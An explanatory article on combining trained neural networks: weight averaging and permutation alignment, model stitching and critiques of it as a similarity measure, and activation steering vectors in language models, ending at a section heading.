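# Model grafting: building neural networks from parts of other trained networks

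## How trained networks can be combined, and why their parts do not fit automatically

Model grafting means building a neural network from parts of other trained networks. The parts may be whole layers, copied or averaged weights, or signals that one network computes and another takes as input. Training a large model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computation. Crisostomi (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that many applications could avoid this by reusing the fast-growing stock of models on the public repository Hugging Face. However, a part from one network seldom works in another, even when both networks have the same design and do the same job equally well.

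### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers called weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, and each position in that list is a hidden unit, or neuron.

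Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. Inside a layer, several attention heads move information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block works on each token separately. The model uses the final state of the stream to compute logits, the scores of all possible next tokens before they are converted to probabilities.

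Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large, general dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller one chosen for some purpose. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or leave them frozen (unchanged) and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that stores the change separately. LoRA is the best-known kind of adapter. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have it as a common ancestor, which matters a great deal when developers combine their parts.

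### Where the joins go

Call the network that supplies a part the donor and the network that receives it the recipient. The result, a composite model, can have its join in any of four places:

- At the activations: the donor runs on an input, and some of the numbers inside it pass into the recipient, often through a stitching layer, a small trained map between the two.
- At the weights: someone copies the donor's weights into the recipient, or averages the two sets, and gets a single network.
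- At the outputs: both models run in full, and a rule combines their logits.
- At a component: one piece of a network, such as its attention mechanism, comes out and another goes in, while most of the rest stays as it was.

"Grafting" has had several meanings. In the 1990s Geoffrey Webb used it for adding branches to a finished decision tree, which classifies a case by a branching series of tests. Grafting in this sense is the inverse of pruning, which removes branches. *GOD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a training method in recommender systems. The method replaces a component of a large frozen "teacher" network with the corresponding component of a smaller "student", using linear projections to convert between the two widths. These hybrids exist only during training, and the student runs alone afterwards. In the broad sense, which covers all four joins, a graft is any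 operation that puts part of one trained network, or something it computes, into another.

### Two networks, one function

Take a network A with one input x, two hidden units and one output. The units compute relu(x) and relu(−x), and the output is their difference:

A(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

The second term is zero when x is positive, and the first term is zero when x is negative, so A returns its input. Its weights are (1, −1) into the hidden units and (1, −1) out of them.

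Network B is A with its two hidden units swapped. Its input weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are (−1, 1). It also returns x, so you can't distinguish the two networks by their inputs and outputs.

Averaging the two networks' weights pairs each 1 with a −1, for both incoming and outgoing weights. Every weight in the averaged network is therefore zero, and it outputs 0 for every input. Given an input of 3, A and B both output 3, but the averaged network outputs 0. Reordering B's units first makes its weights identical to A's, so the average is A again and returns x.

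Like averaging, passing A's hidden activations to B's output weights fails. The result is −relu(x) + relu(−x), which is −x, so every answer has the wrong sign even though both halves work perfectly in their own networks. In this example, a stitching layer would only have to swap the two activations to correct this.

The hidden units in a layer of any size can be reordered without changing the function the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. Suppose a layer has weights W₁ and biases b₁, the next layer has weights W₂, and a permutation matrix P reorders the hidden units between them. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the function unchanged, because relu acts on each unit separately and PᵀP is the identity. A layer of d units has d! orderings, and the counts for successive layers multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts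 the total at about 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 units and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

Inputs and outputs do not have this problem because the data fix their order. The top-left pixel is the same input in both networks, and the class "dog" is the same output. This makes networks easier to join at their outputs, at least when they share a list of classes or a vocabulary.

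Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that independent training runs often learn much the same set of features in a layer, but the random initial weights determine which neuron learns which feature. One can try to prevent this variation, for instance by fixing some weights to the same random values in every run so that each neuron is distinct. Bürgin and colleagues show that whether this works depends on the data. A neuron cut off from one pixel may be able to reconstruct it from correlated pixels and so still take over another neuron's role, which means the order of the neurons can again differ between runs.

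### Why a common ancestor helps

Two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model start with their hidden units in the same order. If fine-tuning does not reshuffle them, unit 17 still has roughly the same function in both copies, so it makes sense to average the two versions of that unit. Crisostomi gives this as part of the reason why models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model combine much more easily than unrelated models.

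The usual test is to walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and watch the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Write A and B for the two sets of weights, L for the loss and λ for the position on the line, from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest value along the way of

L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − λL(A) − (1 − λ)L(B)

Two networks have linear mode connectivity when this barrier is close to zero, so that every mixture of them works about as well as they do. The toy networks are far from meeting this condition. A mixture of them outputs (2λ − 1)²x, which is only a quarter of x when the mixture is three quarters of the way to A. After reordering, the barrier between them is zero.

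Two networks that start from the same random weights do not always end up linearly connected. Crisostomi describes a 2020 experiment in which Jonathan Frankle and colleagues partly trained a network, split it into two copies, and continued training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They varied when the split happened. For standard vision models, copies that split after a point early in training ended up linearly connected. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) calls this the spawning method and lists it, along with permutation, as one of two known ways to get linearly connected networks. Fine-tuning resembles spawning with a very long shared run, since most of the training happens during pretraining, before the copies split.

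### Matching the units of strangers

In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in the order of units account for nearly all the difficulty of combining networks with no shared history, and that most solutions found by ordinary training would be linearly connected if their units were suitably reordered. *Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues, was the best-known attempt to find that order and offered three methods for doing so.

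Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs the units that respond most alike. For each layer this is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs, which fast algorithms can solve exactly. Weight matching needs no data because it pairs units by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights. However, the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all the layers together is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes, which generally takes seconds to a few minutes. The last method learns the reordering by training to reduce the loss of the midpoint network. It gave the best results but needed far more computation.

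Using these tools, they reported the first zero-barrier path between two independently trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A barrier remained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, so the effect, where it occurs, must depend on which solutions training reaches and not on the architecture alone.

Even when units are matched well, the averaged network can have activations of the wrong size. REPAIR, published by Keller Jordan and colleagues in 2022, corrects this by rescaling each unit's activations. When the two networks are averaged equally, the mean and standard deviation of those activations end up halfway between their values in the original networks. The ResNet result had needed a modified network. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues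 (2025) credit this kind of recalibration with extending that result to networks with the more usual batch normalization.

Later work has narrowed the claim in two respects, the first of which is the number of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence concerned pairs. For each pair some reordering works, but nobody had shown that a single reordering of a network fits it to all the others at once. Crisostomi found a sign of this problem. When Git Re-Basin reorders network A to match B, then C, then A again, the network ends up in a different low-loss region from the one it started in. His own method maps every network to one shared ordering, so the same round trip returns the original network exactly, and he reports accuracy gains of up to 20% when merging five models.

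The other is width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that earlier successes needed very wide networks, such as a ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, and that with enough width the reordering is unnecessary. In the toy example, suppose A and B have four hidden units each, and A uses only the first two and B only the last two, with zeros elsewhere. The average then contains both networks side by side with their weights halved, and it outputs x/2, which is half the correct size. In a classifier, rescaling the logits by a single factor (temperature calibration) corrects this. The averaged network behaves like an ensemble of its parents.

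*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) uses a different kind of reordering. Weight matching tries to pair similar units, whereas this method searches for orders that keep the two networks from interfering with each other. It then adds the weights instead of averaging them. The method needs less extra width, and it merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. Weight matching does poorly in this case, perhaps because two networks trained on different things have few similar units to pair.

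### What changes with large transformers

In a transformer, the hidden coordinates are even less fixed. The normalization step at the start of each block divides a vector by its size, which rotation does not change. Multiplying the entire residual stream by any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) therefore leaves the model's output exactly the same, provided that every layer's input weights undo the rotation and its output weights apply it. Attention heads can also be reordered, and within each head, a change to the key weights can cancel any invertible change to the query weights. The space of equivalent models is therefore continuous, and reordering units covers only a small part of it.

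Theus and colleagues searched this larger space by training the rotation and the reorderings to directly minimize the loss of the mixed network. This removed the barrier for small image transformers but only reduced it for a six-layer model in the style of GPT-2. The learned reorderings were essentially those that weight matching had already found, and nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream.

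In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach to models of up to 7 billion weights. They also used the symmetries inside the attention heads and transformed both models instead of one. The table gives loss barriers. For a language model, a barrier of 1 multiplies perplexity (the exponential of the loss, where lower is better) by about 2.7.

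| Pair of models and test data | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2 style, BookCorpus (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet (Li and Shen) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-410M, WikiText (Li and Shen) | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B, WikiText (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
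| Pythia-6.9B, WikiText (Li and Shen) | 3.74 | not given | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B, WikiText (Li and Shen) | 8.10 | not given | 1.53 |

Weight matching, which worked well on small networks, does not help ViT-Large and makes the two mid-sized Pythia pairs slightly worse. Learned alignment removes most of the barrier, but takes about a day on four graphics processors for the largest models. The remaining barrier varies a lot between families. The two Pythia models in each pair were trained on nearly the same text, one on the collection known as the Pile and the other on a version of it without duplicates. The midpoint of the pair with 6.9 billion weights has a perplexity of 15.7, compared with about 13 for either parent. The OLMo midpoint has a perplexity of 51.8, compared with about 11 for its parents.

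Even the good figures probably overstate how well the method works. A tenth of the way along the aligned Pythia-6.9B path, perplexity drops to 9.7, well below that of both parents. Alignment does not change the parents' own behaviour, but Li and Shen trained it on WikiText and tested on held-out WikiText, so some of the low loss along the path probably comes from fitting that kind of text. Their results on other tasks also suggest this. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scores 83.9%, the unaligned mixture 35.5% and the aligned one 64.4%. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations and where guessing scores 50%, the original scores 71.0% and the aligned mixture 56.4%, only two points above the unaligned one. Li and Shen suggest that training the alignment on more data might close the gap, but nobody has yet shown this. The method so far applies only to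 pairs with compatible architectures, dimensions and tokenization, so it could not join a Pythia model to an OLMo model.

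## Joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a stitching layer. Let a(x) be the activations that the donor's early layers produce for an input x, let S be the stitching layer, and let R be the recipient's later layers. The composite model is

F(x) = R(S(a(x)))

Grafting removes the recipient's own early layers. If b(x) denotes their activations, the original recipient was R(b(x)), and S must turn a(x) into something that R can use in place of b(x). In the two-unit example of the previous section, S only had to swap two numbers. Larger networks also differ in how they scale and mix their features, so S must be trained on data. Both networks stay frozen during this training, and only the weights of S change.

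### A stitching layer worked out by hand

Suppose that the donor and the recipient each have two activations at the cut. Running both networks on the same three inputs gives these pairs:

| Input | Donor's activations | Recipient's activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

A linear S is a 2 × 2 table of weights whose columns are its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Inputs 1 and 2 therefore settle all four weights, and the result is

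S(p, q) = (q, 2p)

This S swaps the two activations and doubles one of them. It correctly turns input 3 into (1, 2). Only input 3 tests S, because some linear map would fit inputs 1 and 2 whatever their targets were.

For a fourth input, the donor produces (2, 1) and the recipient produces (1, 3). S gives (1, 4), which is wrong by 1 in the second place. No linear map can get all four inputs right, because (2, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a linear map that gets those two right has to send (2, 1) to (0, 2) + (1, 2) = (1, 4). Adding a constant to S, which makes it affine, doesn't solve this either.

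Refitting S to all four pairs by least squares gives S(p, q) = (q, 5p/3). The total squared error falls from 1 to 1/3, but S is now off by 1/3 on three inputs, including two it got right before. The nonlinear map S(p, q) = (q, 2p − relu(2p − 3)) fits all four pairs exactly, but it might not fit a fifth.

How much the error matters depends on R. If the recipient's next layer responds only to whether the second activation is above 1, a value of 4 works as well as 3. If later layers amplify the difference, the output may be badly wrong.

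### Where to cut, and how much the stitching layer may do

Most experiments cut two networks of the same architecture at the same depth. The formula doesn't require this, but two networks with n layers each have about n² pairs of cut points, which is too many to try in large models.

The shapes of the activations also have to match. A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, holds its activations on a grid, with a list of numbers at each position. A transformer holds a list for each token. The usual connecting layer S applies the same linear map to each position or token separately, which is called a 1×1 convolution. It can change the length of each list but can't move information between positions. *BioX-Bridge* (2025), a method for connecting models of different body signals, notes that such a layer is often enough when the two representations are similar and have the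 same number of tokens or positions. These conditions don't hold across different kinds of signal, because both the meaning and the size of the activations differ.

S must be flexible enough to handle differences in the order of units, which would otherwise break the join, but not so flexible that it can connect almost any two networks. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that if the recipient's layers can also change, the composite can perform well even when the donor is an untrained network with random weights. They therefore kept S linear and used an untrained donor as a control. The untrained donor's later layers stitched badly, but its earliest layers stitched with little loss, so a good stitch near the input is poor evidence that a donor has learned anything useful.

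### Three ways to fit the stitching layer

- Direct matching minimizes the average of ‖S(a(x)) − b(x)‖² over a set of inputs. This is the least-squares fit of the worked example. It needs no labels, and the activations of both networks can be recorded once and reused.
- Task-loss training minimizes the error of the whole composite, loss(F(x), y), where y is the correct answer. The training signal travels back through the frozen R to reach S.
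- Final-feature matching minimizes the average of ‖R(S(a(x))) − R(b(x))‖², with R ending at the recipient's last layer of features, just before the part that gives the answer. It also needs no labels, but every training step has to run R.

Direct matching weights all errors at the cut equally, although some may have no effect on R's output and others may be amplified. Task-loss training has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalize errors that leave R's output unchanged. If the second activation in the worked example has no effect on R's output, S can produce 1,000 instead of 2 without changing the loss. The composite can therefore score perfectly with activations that the recipient never produced in its own training. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that this is one of several reasons task-loss training may be very misleading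 for comparing representations. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, call direct matching potentially too strict and fitting to outputs potentially too forgiving. They propose matching the recipient's activations at every layer from the join up to the last layer of features.

### From a measuring instrument to a way of building models

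Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to find out whether different networks learn equivalent representations. They called the combined networks "Franken-CNNs" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). *NinaXander* (2026), which tries to connect frozen recurrent and transformer language models, describes the pairs of networks they studied. In some pairs, one network had learned from ImageNet's photographs of objects and the other from Places, a collection of scenes. Other pairs had different architectures.

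In 2021 Bansal and colleagues applied the method more broadly, measuring a stitching penalty, which is the composite's error minus the recipient's error. On CIFAR-10, they trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and stitched them at every layer. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. When they stitched donors trained on ImageNet without labels to a recipient trained with labels, the penalty was up to 5 points. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks does much worse, because there is no stitching layer to correct for differences in the order of their units.

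Some donors improved the recipient. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000, and donors that were wider or had trained for longer also raised accuracy. Bansal and colleagues then trained donors only to tell animals from objects. The first half of these donors' layers worked as well in a recipient that sorted images into ten classes as the recipient's own layers did. The researchers concluded that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and that better networks learn better versions of them.

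Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently reached a similar result, finding that a single affine layer could match networks with the same architecture and different starting weights surprisingly well. They also fitted S using the recipient's own outputs as targets instead of the correct answers, and the two kinds of target gave highly correlated results. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used an affine map to transfer features found in one language model to another, which makes it possible to reuse probes and steering vectors.

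Relative representations, which Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoid the need to train S. They describe each input with one number for each of a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors. The number is the cosine of the angle between the input's list of activations and the anchor's, which measures how similar the two are. If one network's activations are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of another's, the angles are the same in both networks, so the descriptions are too. Later layers trained on such descriptions can then accept them from either network.

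The worked example shows when relative representations fail. With inputs 1 and 2 as the anchors, input 3 has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them in the donor, but 0.89 and 0.45 in the recipient, where one activation is twice as large. Relative representations can't correct this unequal stretching, although a trained S easily can. Someone must also train the recipient's later layers to take cosines as input before joining the networks, because an ordinary recipient hasn't been trained to do so.

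### Stitching large image models

The early experiments joined small networks that had usually learned from the same dataset. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined large image models, each trained on different data. DINOv2 learned from images alone, while SigLIP 2 and CLIP learned from images paired with text. The main experiment used DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which had 24 layers each. S was a small network with one nonlinear step, and the joined network had to classify satellite images from the fMoW dataset.

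Direct matching brought the activations at the cut very close to the recipient's, but for joins near the input, the final features were still quite different because small errors had built up through the frozen layers. Task-loss training did even worse for these early joins. With DINOv2 as the donor and a join after layer 2, the composite reached 25.1%, compared with 46.7% for DINOv2 alone and 53.5% for SigLIP 2 alone when a linear classifier reads their final features. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to the many frozen layers between S and the output, which leave S with a weak training signal.

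To solve this, they fitted S by final-feature matching and then trained it further with the task loss. They also ran a control that earlier studies mostly lacked, in which they inserted the same S into a single model and trained it in the same way. The table gives accuracy on fMoW in percent.

| Model and method | Join at layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP 2, task loss only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 62.3 | 68.6 |
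| DINOv2 into SigLIP 2, final features first | 51.7 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP 2 into DINOv2, task loss only | 38.7 | 50.7 | 64.4 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP 2 into DINOv2, final features first | 53.8 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Control: S inside DINOv2 alone | not given | 41.5 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| Control: S inside SigLIP 2 alone | not given | 50.5 | 62.0 | 68.9 |

The composites joined at layer 22 beat both original models by nearly 20 points or more. Most of this gain comes from adding S and training it on satellite images, which raises the score of DINOv2 alone from 46.7% to 69.9%. Using both models adds another 1.9 or 2.3 points, depending on which model is the donor.

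The control is weak for joins at layer 6, so the larger advantage measured there is less convincing than it looks. DINOv2 scores 41.5% with S inserted at layer 6, which is less than it scores without S. An S that passed its input through unchanged would have done better.

In Mai and colleagues' tests on satellite images, animal species and aircraft types, 16 of 18 composites beat the better control, and two on aircraft fell slightly short. These results nearly match their claim that the composites consistently outperform the controls. I put more weight on the small gains at late joins than on the large gains at early joins, and on this evidence the benefit of combining these models is real but modest.

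Which model supplies the early layers also matters. CLIP, the weakest model tested, did well as a recipient, but when it was the donor, the composites were better than CLIP alone and worse than the stronger recipient. This is probably because the later layers can't recover details that the early layers have thrown away.

One S could serve several tasks without being fitted to each, at least between these two models. Mai and colleagues also trained S on 1.1 million general images, matching only the final features and joining the models at layer 22. With this S, accuracy on fMoW was less than a point lower in both directions than with an S trained on satellite images. On animal species, accuracy was unchanged in one direction and about two points higher in the other.

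They used this to save computation in language models that process images with two image models. Their "Stitch Tree" runs the early layers of only one image model, then branches into the later layers of each. With CLIP and DINOv2, sharing 22 layers gave 45% of the benefit of a full second model with 4.3% extra resources, and sharing 14 layers gave 84% with 39% extra resources.

### Choosing which layers to join

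*Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023) uses stitching to make many models of different sizes from a few pretrained ones, such as the small, medium and large versions of an image transformer. It adds stitching layers between these models at many depths, and each stitching layer creates a route that starts in one model and ends in another. Each training step uses a route picked at random, so that all the routes improve together. A developer can then choose a route that suits a particular device's computing power. *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation* (2023) describes the method's two rules for forming routes: they join models that are nearest in size, and they go from the smaller model to the larger one.

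StitchNet, from the same year, chains fragments of several pretrained networks. It picks fragments using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard score of how similar two sets of activations are. However, CKA can be a poor predictor of how well networks stitch together. Bansal and colleagues found pairs of networks with CKA as low as 0.35 at some layers but a stitching penalty of no more than 3 points.

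Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, compare guesses instead of activations. They attach a simple classifier to each block of layers in both models and train it to guess the final answer from that block's activations. The difference between two sets of guesses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the guesses are identical. For a join from donor block i to the recipient after block j, the score is

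D(donor block i, recipient block j) / D(recipient block j, recipient block j + 1)

A lower score is better. The top of the fraction measures how much S would have to change. The bottom measures how much the recipient's next block usually changes the guesses, on the theory that a block that changes them a lot can also correct a mismatch. If the donor's guesses differ from the recipient's by 0.2 and the next block usually changes them by 0.4, the score is 0.5. If the next block changes them by only 0.1, the score is 2. Calculating the score doesn't require building the composite, which saves a lot of work when three models from the Swin family of image transformers allow 1,152 possible joins.

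On ImageNet, the joins selected by this score were up to 1.21 points more accurate than those of *Stitchable Neural Networks* for the same computation. For the Swin family, the area under the curve of accuracy against computation rose from 0.835 to 0.895. Nearly all of this increase came from the choice of models to join. The older rule joins the tiny model to the small one and the small one to the base, while KLAS joins the tiny model directly to the base because their final answers are the most alike. When Sanyal and colleagues kept the older choice of models and used their score only to select the layers, the area rose by 0.007. For DeiT, another family, the older rule already selected the right models.

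These experiments also provide limited evidence about frozen parts, because Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned the stitched networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and don't make clear whether only the stitching layers changed. They tried the method on language models too, by joining the early layers of a Llama model with 1 billion weights to the later layers of one with 3 billion. The resulting answers overlapped slightly more with reference answers than those of composites chosen by layer count. That result measures only wording, on one benchmark and after further fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that large language models stitch well.

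Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, joins very early layers to very late ones and layers of different architectures, which the usual rules exclude. A linear S isn't enough for these joins, so Traft uses a nonlinear S, narrowed in the middle to save computation, and resizes the grid of activations to fit the recipient. With these changes, a network made from the lower layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a transformer, came close to the original models' accuracy on ImageNet.

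*ReStNet* (2025) reports a similar join on ImageNette, an easy subset of ImageNet with ten classes. Its composite of ResNet-18 and Swin-Tiny reached 99.72% accuracy after training 30,000 weights, compared with 99.49% for Swin-Tiny with 27.5 million trained weights. Both scores are so close to 100% that the difference means little, but the composite required training far fewer weights.

### Does a working stitch mean that two networks represent the same things?

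A stitch can succeed even if the activations R receives have nothing to do with the features it normally uses, because they only have to lead R to the right answer. This weakens the inference made by Lenc and Vedaldi, and later by Bansal and colleagues, who took R's success with the donor's activations as evidence that the two networks represent similar information.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to layers of different shapes and found that late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. This was an early sign that stitching can work even between layers that do different jobs. Hernandez and colleagues still thought the method was a meaningful way to compare networks, since two representations that serve the same purpose must in some sense hold similar information.

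Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) disagree in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, where they built cases in which the right answer was known in advance. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits by shape and ignore the background colour, and another on plain patches of colour. They stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The composite did better than the shape network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks are therefore compatible, even though one uses only colour and the other only shape.

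Because the colour network might have passed on some information about shape, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images used to fit and test S. The composite still reached 100% at every layer. They then replaced the donor with random noise arranged in ten clusters, one per class, and the stitching also worked.

The worked example shows why this is possible. Inputs 1 and 2 could have had any targets, because a linear map can send two independent points anywhere. Similarly, the centres of ten clusters in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always independent, so a linear S can send each centre to a place that R already labels as required. Fitting S requires only information about which cluster is which, and the training data provide that. Smith and colleagues similarly propose that the representations align because they are well clustered, and they found that accuracy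 fell when they added more noise around each centre.

An experiment with a single network shows this more clearly. A digit classifier was cut and stitched back to itself, and the stitching layer S was trained with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked, particularly in the later layers. The network must represent 7 and 8 differently to tell them apart, yet S could still map the representation of a 7 to one that the later layers classified as an 8.

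The success of stitching still depends on where the networks are joined. Clustered noise fed into an ImageNet classifier gave accuracy below 5% for joins before either of the first two blocks, and at least 96.6% for all later joins. When the front of an ImageNet network was stitched into a birdsong classifier, the result exceeded the birdsong classifier's own accuracy of 78% only when the join came just before the last layer. The criticism is therefore strongest for late joins, where the donor has already sorted its inputs into classes, and weaker for early joins, although Bansal and colleagues' results with untrained donors are a different reason for caution there.

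Smith and colleagues also question whether stitching can rank networks by quality. In the coloured-digit experiments, two networks could each improve the other when they swapped roles as donor and recipient, so each would have to be better than the other. Even a network stitched to itself improved, which means that S contributed to the improvement. The control used by Mai and colleagues addresses this problem, and Bansal and colleagues' claim that better donors caused the improvements they saw would be more convincing with it.

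A composite model can fail in use even if it is perfectly accurate on the data used to fit S. The digit classifier fed by the colour network scores perfectly as long as colour and digit go together. It must fail when they don't, because its early layers never learned to pass on shape, even though its later layers come from a network that relied on shape. Finding such failures requires testing on inputs where the possible cues disagree.

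### A stricter test

Athanasiadis and colleagues accept the criticism but think that stitching can be repaired. Their method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also checks what each network ignores. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it into an image x′ that produces almost the same activations in the donor as x does, even though x′ may look meaningless to a person.

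They then fit S on the x′ images, with the recipient's own response to x′ as the target, and test the composite on ordinary images. Suppose the donor responds only to colour and x is a 7 on a red background. Then x′ could be red noise. The recipient responds to shape, and x′ contains no 7, so S learns to map "red" to the recipient's response to noise, and the composite fails on real digits. If both networks were insensitive to the same features, the recipient would respond to x′ much as it does to x, and S would learn the usual map. Fitting S to the correct labels would defeat the purpose, because x′ keeps the label of x and the target would not depend on the recipient's response to x′.

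The experiment used four donors and one recipient, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The donors were the recipient itself, a network with different starting weights, one that had mostly learned without labels, and one trained on images in which a few coloured pixels revealed the class. Under ordinary stitching, all four appeared similar to the recipient in the deep layers. Under the stricter test, similarity fell further the more the donor differed from the recipient, and it soon dropped to chance for the donor that relied on the coloured pixels. The pattern held for other architectures and for a larger set of photographs.

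Under the stricter test, networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) differ from networks without this training, although ordinary stitching had earlier suggested that the two are similar. Pairs of resistant networks are more alike in this test than any other combination.

This clearly improves on ordinary stitching, but it may be too severe. The x′ images are unlike any input either network will receive in use. Two networks could rely on the same cues in real photographs but respond differently to optimized noise, and the test would then underestimate their similarity. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary networks do have such peculiar responses and that adversarial training reduces them, which could account for part of the high similarity between resistant networks. They acknowledge that there is no independent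 measure of true similarity to check their results against, and their experiments cover only image classifiers.

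## Changing a running model with vectors and outputs from another

A stitched model runs only part of each parent. Another kind of graft keeps the whole recipient and, while it runs, adds a vector inside one of its layers or a correction to its logits. The weights don't change, so a developer can strengthen, weaken or remove the effect between requests. Most of the evidence about added vectors comes from experiments that used vectors taken from the same model, and the weaknesses found there also apply to vectors from another model.

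### How a steering vector is made

Moving a model's activations in a fixed direction often makes some behaviour more common. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a simple way of doing this in 2023, and Nina Rimsky and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition, the version that many later studies test. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues describe the procedure in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025).

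It starts from questions that each have two answers, y⁺, which shows the behaviour, and y⁻, which doesn't. For honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as y⁺ and "No" as y⁻. The model reads each question x with each answer in turn, and the researcher records the residual stream at the answer token, at one chosen layer. Writing a(x, y) for that record, the steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

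s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Subtraction cancels whatever the two records share, such as the topic of the question. When the model is in use, the researcher adds λs to the residual stream at the same layer, and the later layers work on the shifted activations. The multiplier λ sets the strength of the shift, and a negative λ reverses its direction.

Suppose a layer has two activations and three questions give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their average is s = (1, 1). This vector points roughly the same way as the first two differences, but adding it raises the first activation for every question, including the third, where that activation should fall. Real steering vectors have thousands of entries and come from hundreds of questions, but averaging can hide the same kind of disagreement.

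### What the strength does

The multiplier alone doesn't measure how strong the push is, because activations are larger in some layers than in others. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and stormy passages, measures the push as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. If the stream's average length is 10, adding (1, 1) once is a push of 14%, and adding it five times is 71%.

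That project tried eight strengths between 5% and 50% at each of 28 layers, for a total of 224 settings. Moderate to high strengths in the middle layers gave the most control, but the text became less coherent as the strength rose. Steering from calm to storm was easier than the reverse.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar conflict across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As they raised the steering strength, the target trait grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate setting and then weakened, probably because the text was degrading. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. A few formatting habits were exceptions and benefited from higher strengths. In a test with a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples remained usable at higher strengths.

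Part of the damage comes from steering by the same amount regardless of the current activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared this uniform steering with two variants that shift activations in a more controlled way, using vectors for honesty and compassion in Qwen3.6-27B. As the strength grew, uniform steering moved the activations further from their target and reduced coherence, while the variants kept them much closer to the target.

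### Why it works on some questions and backfires on others

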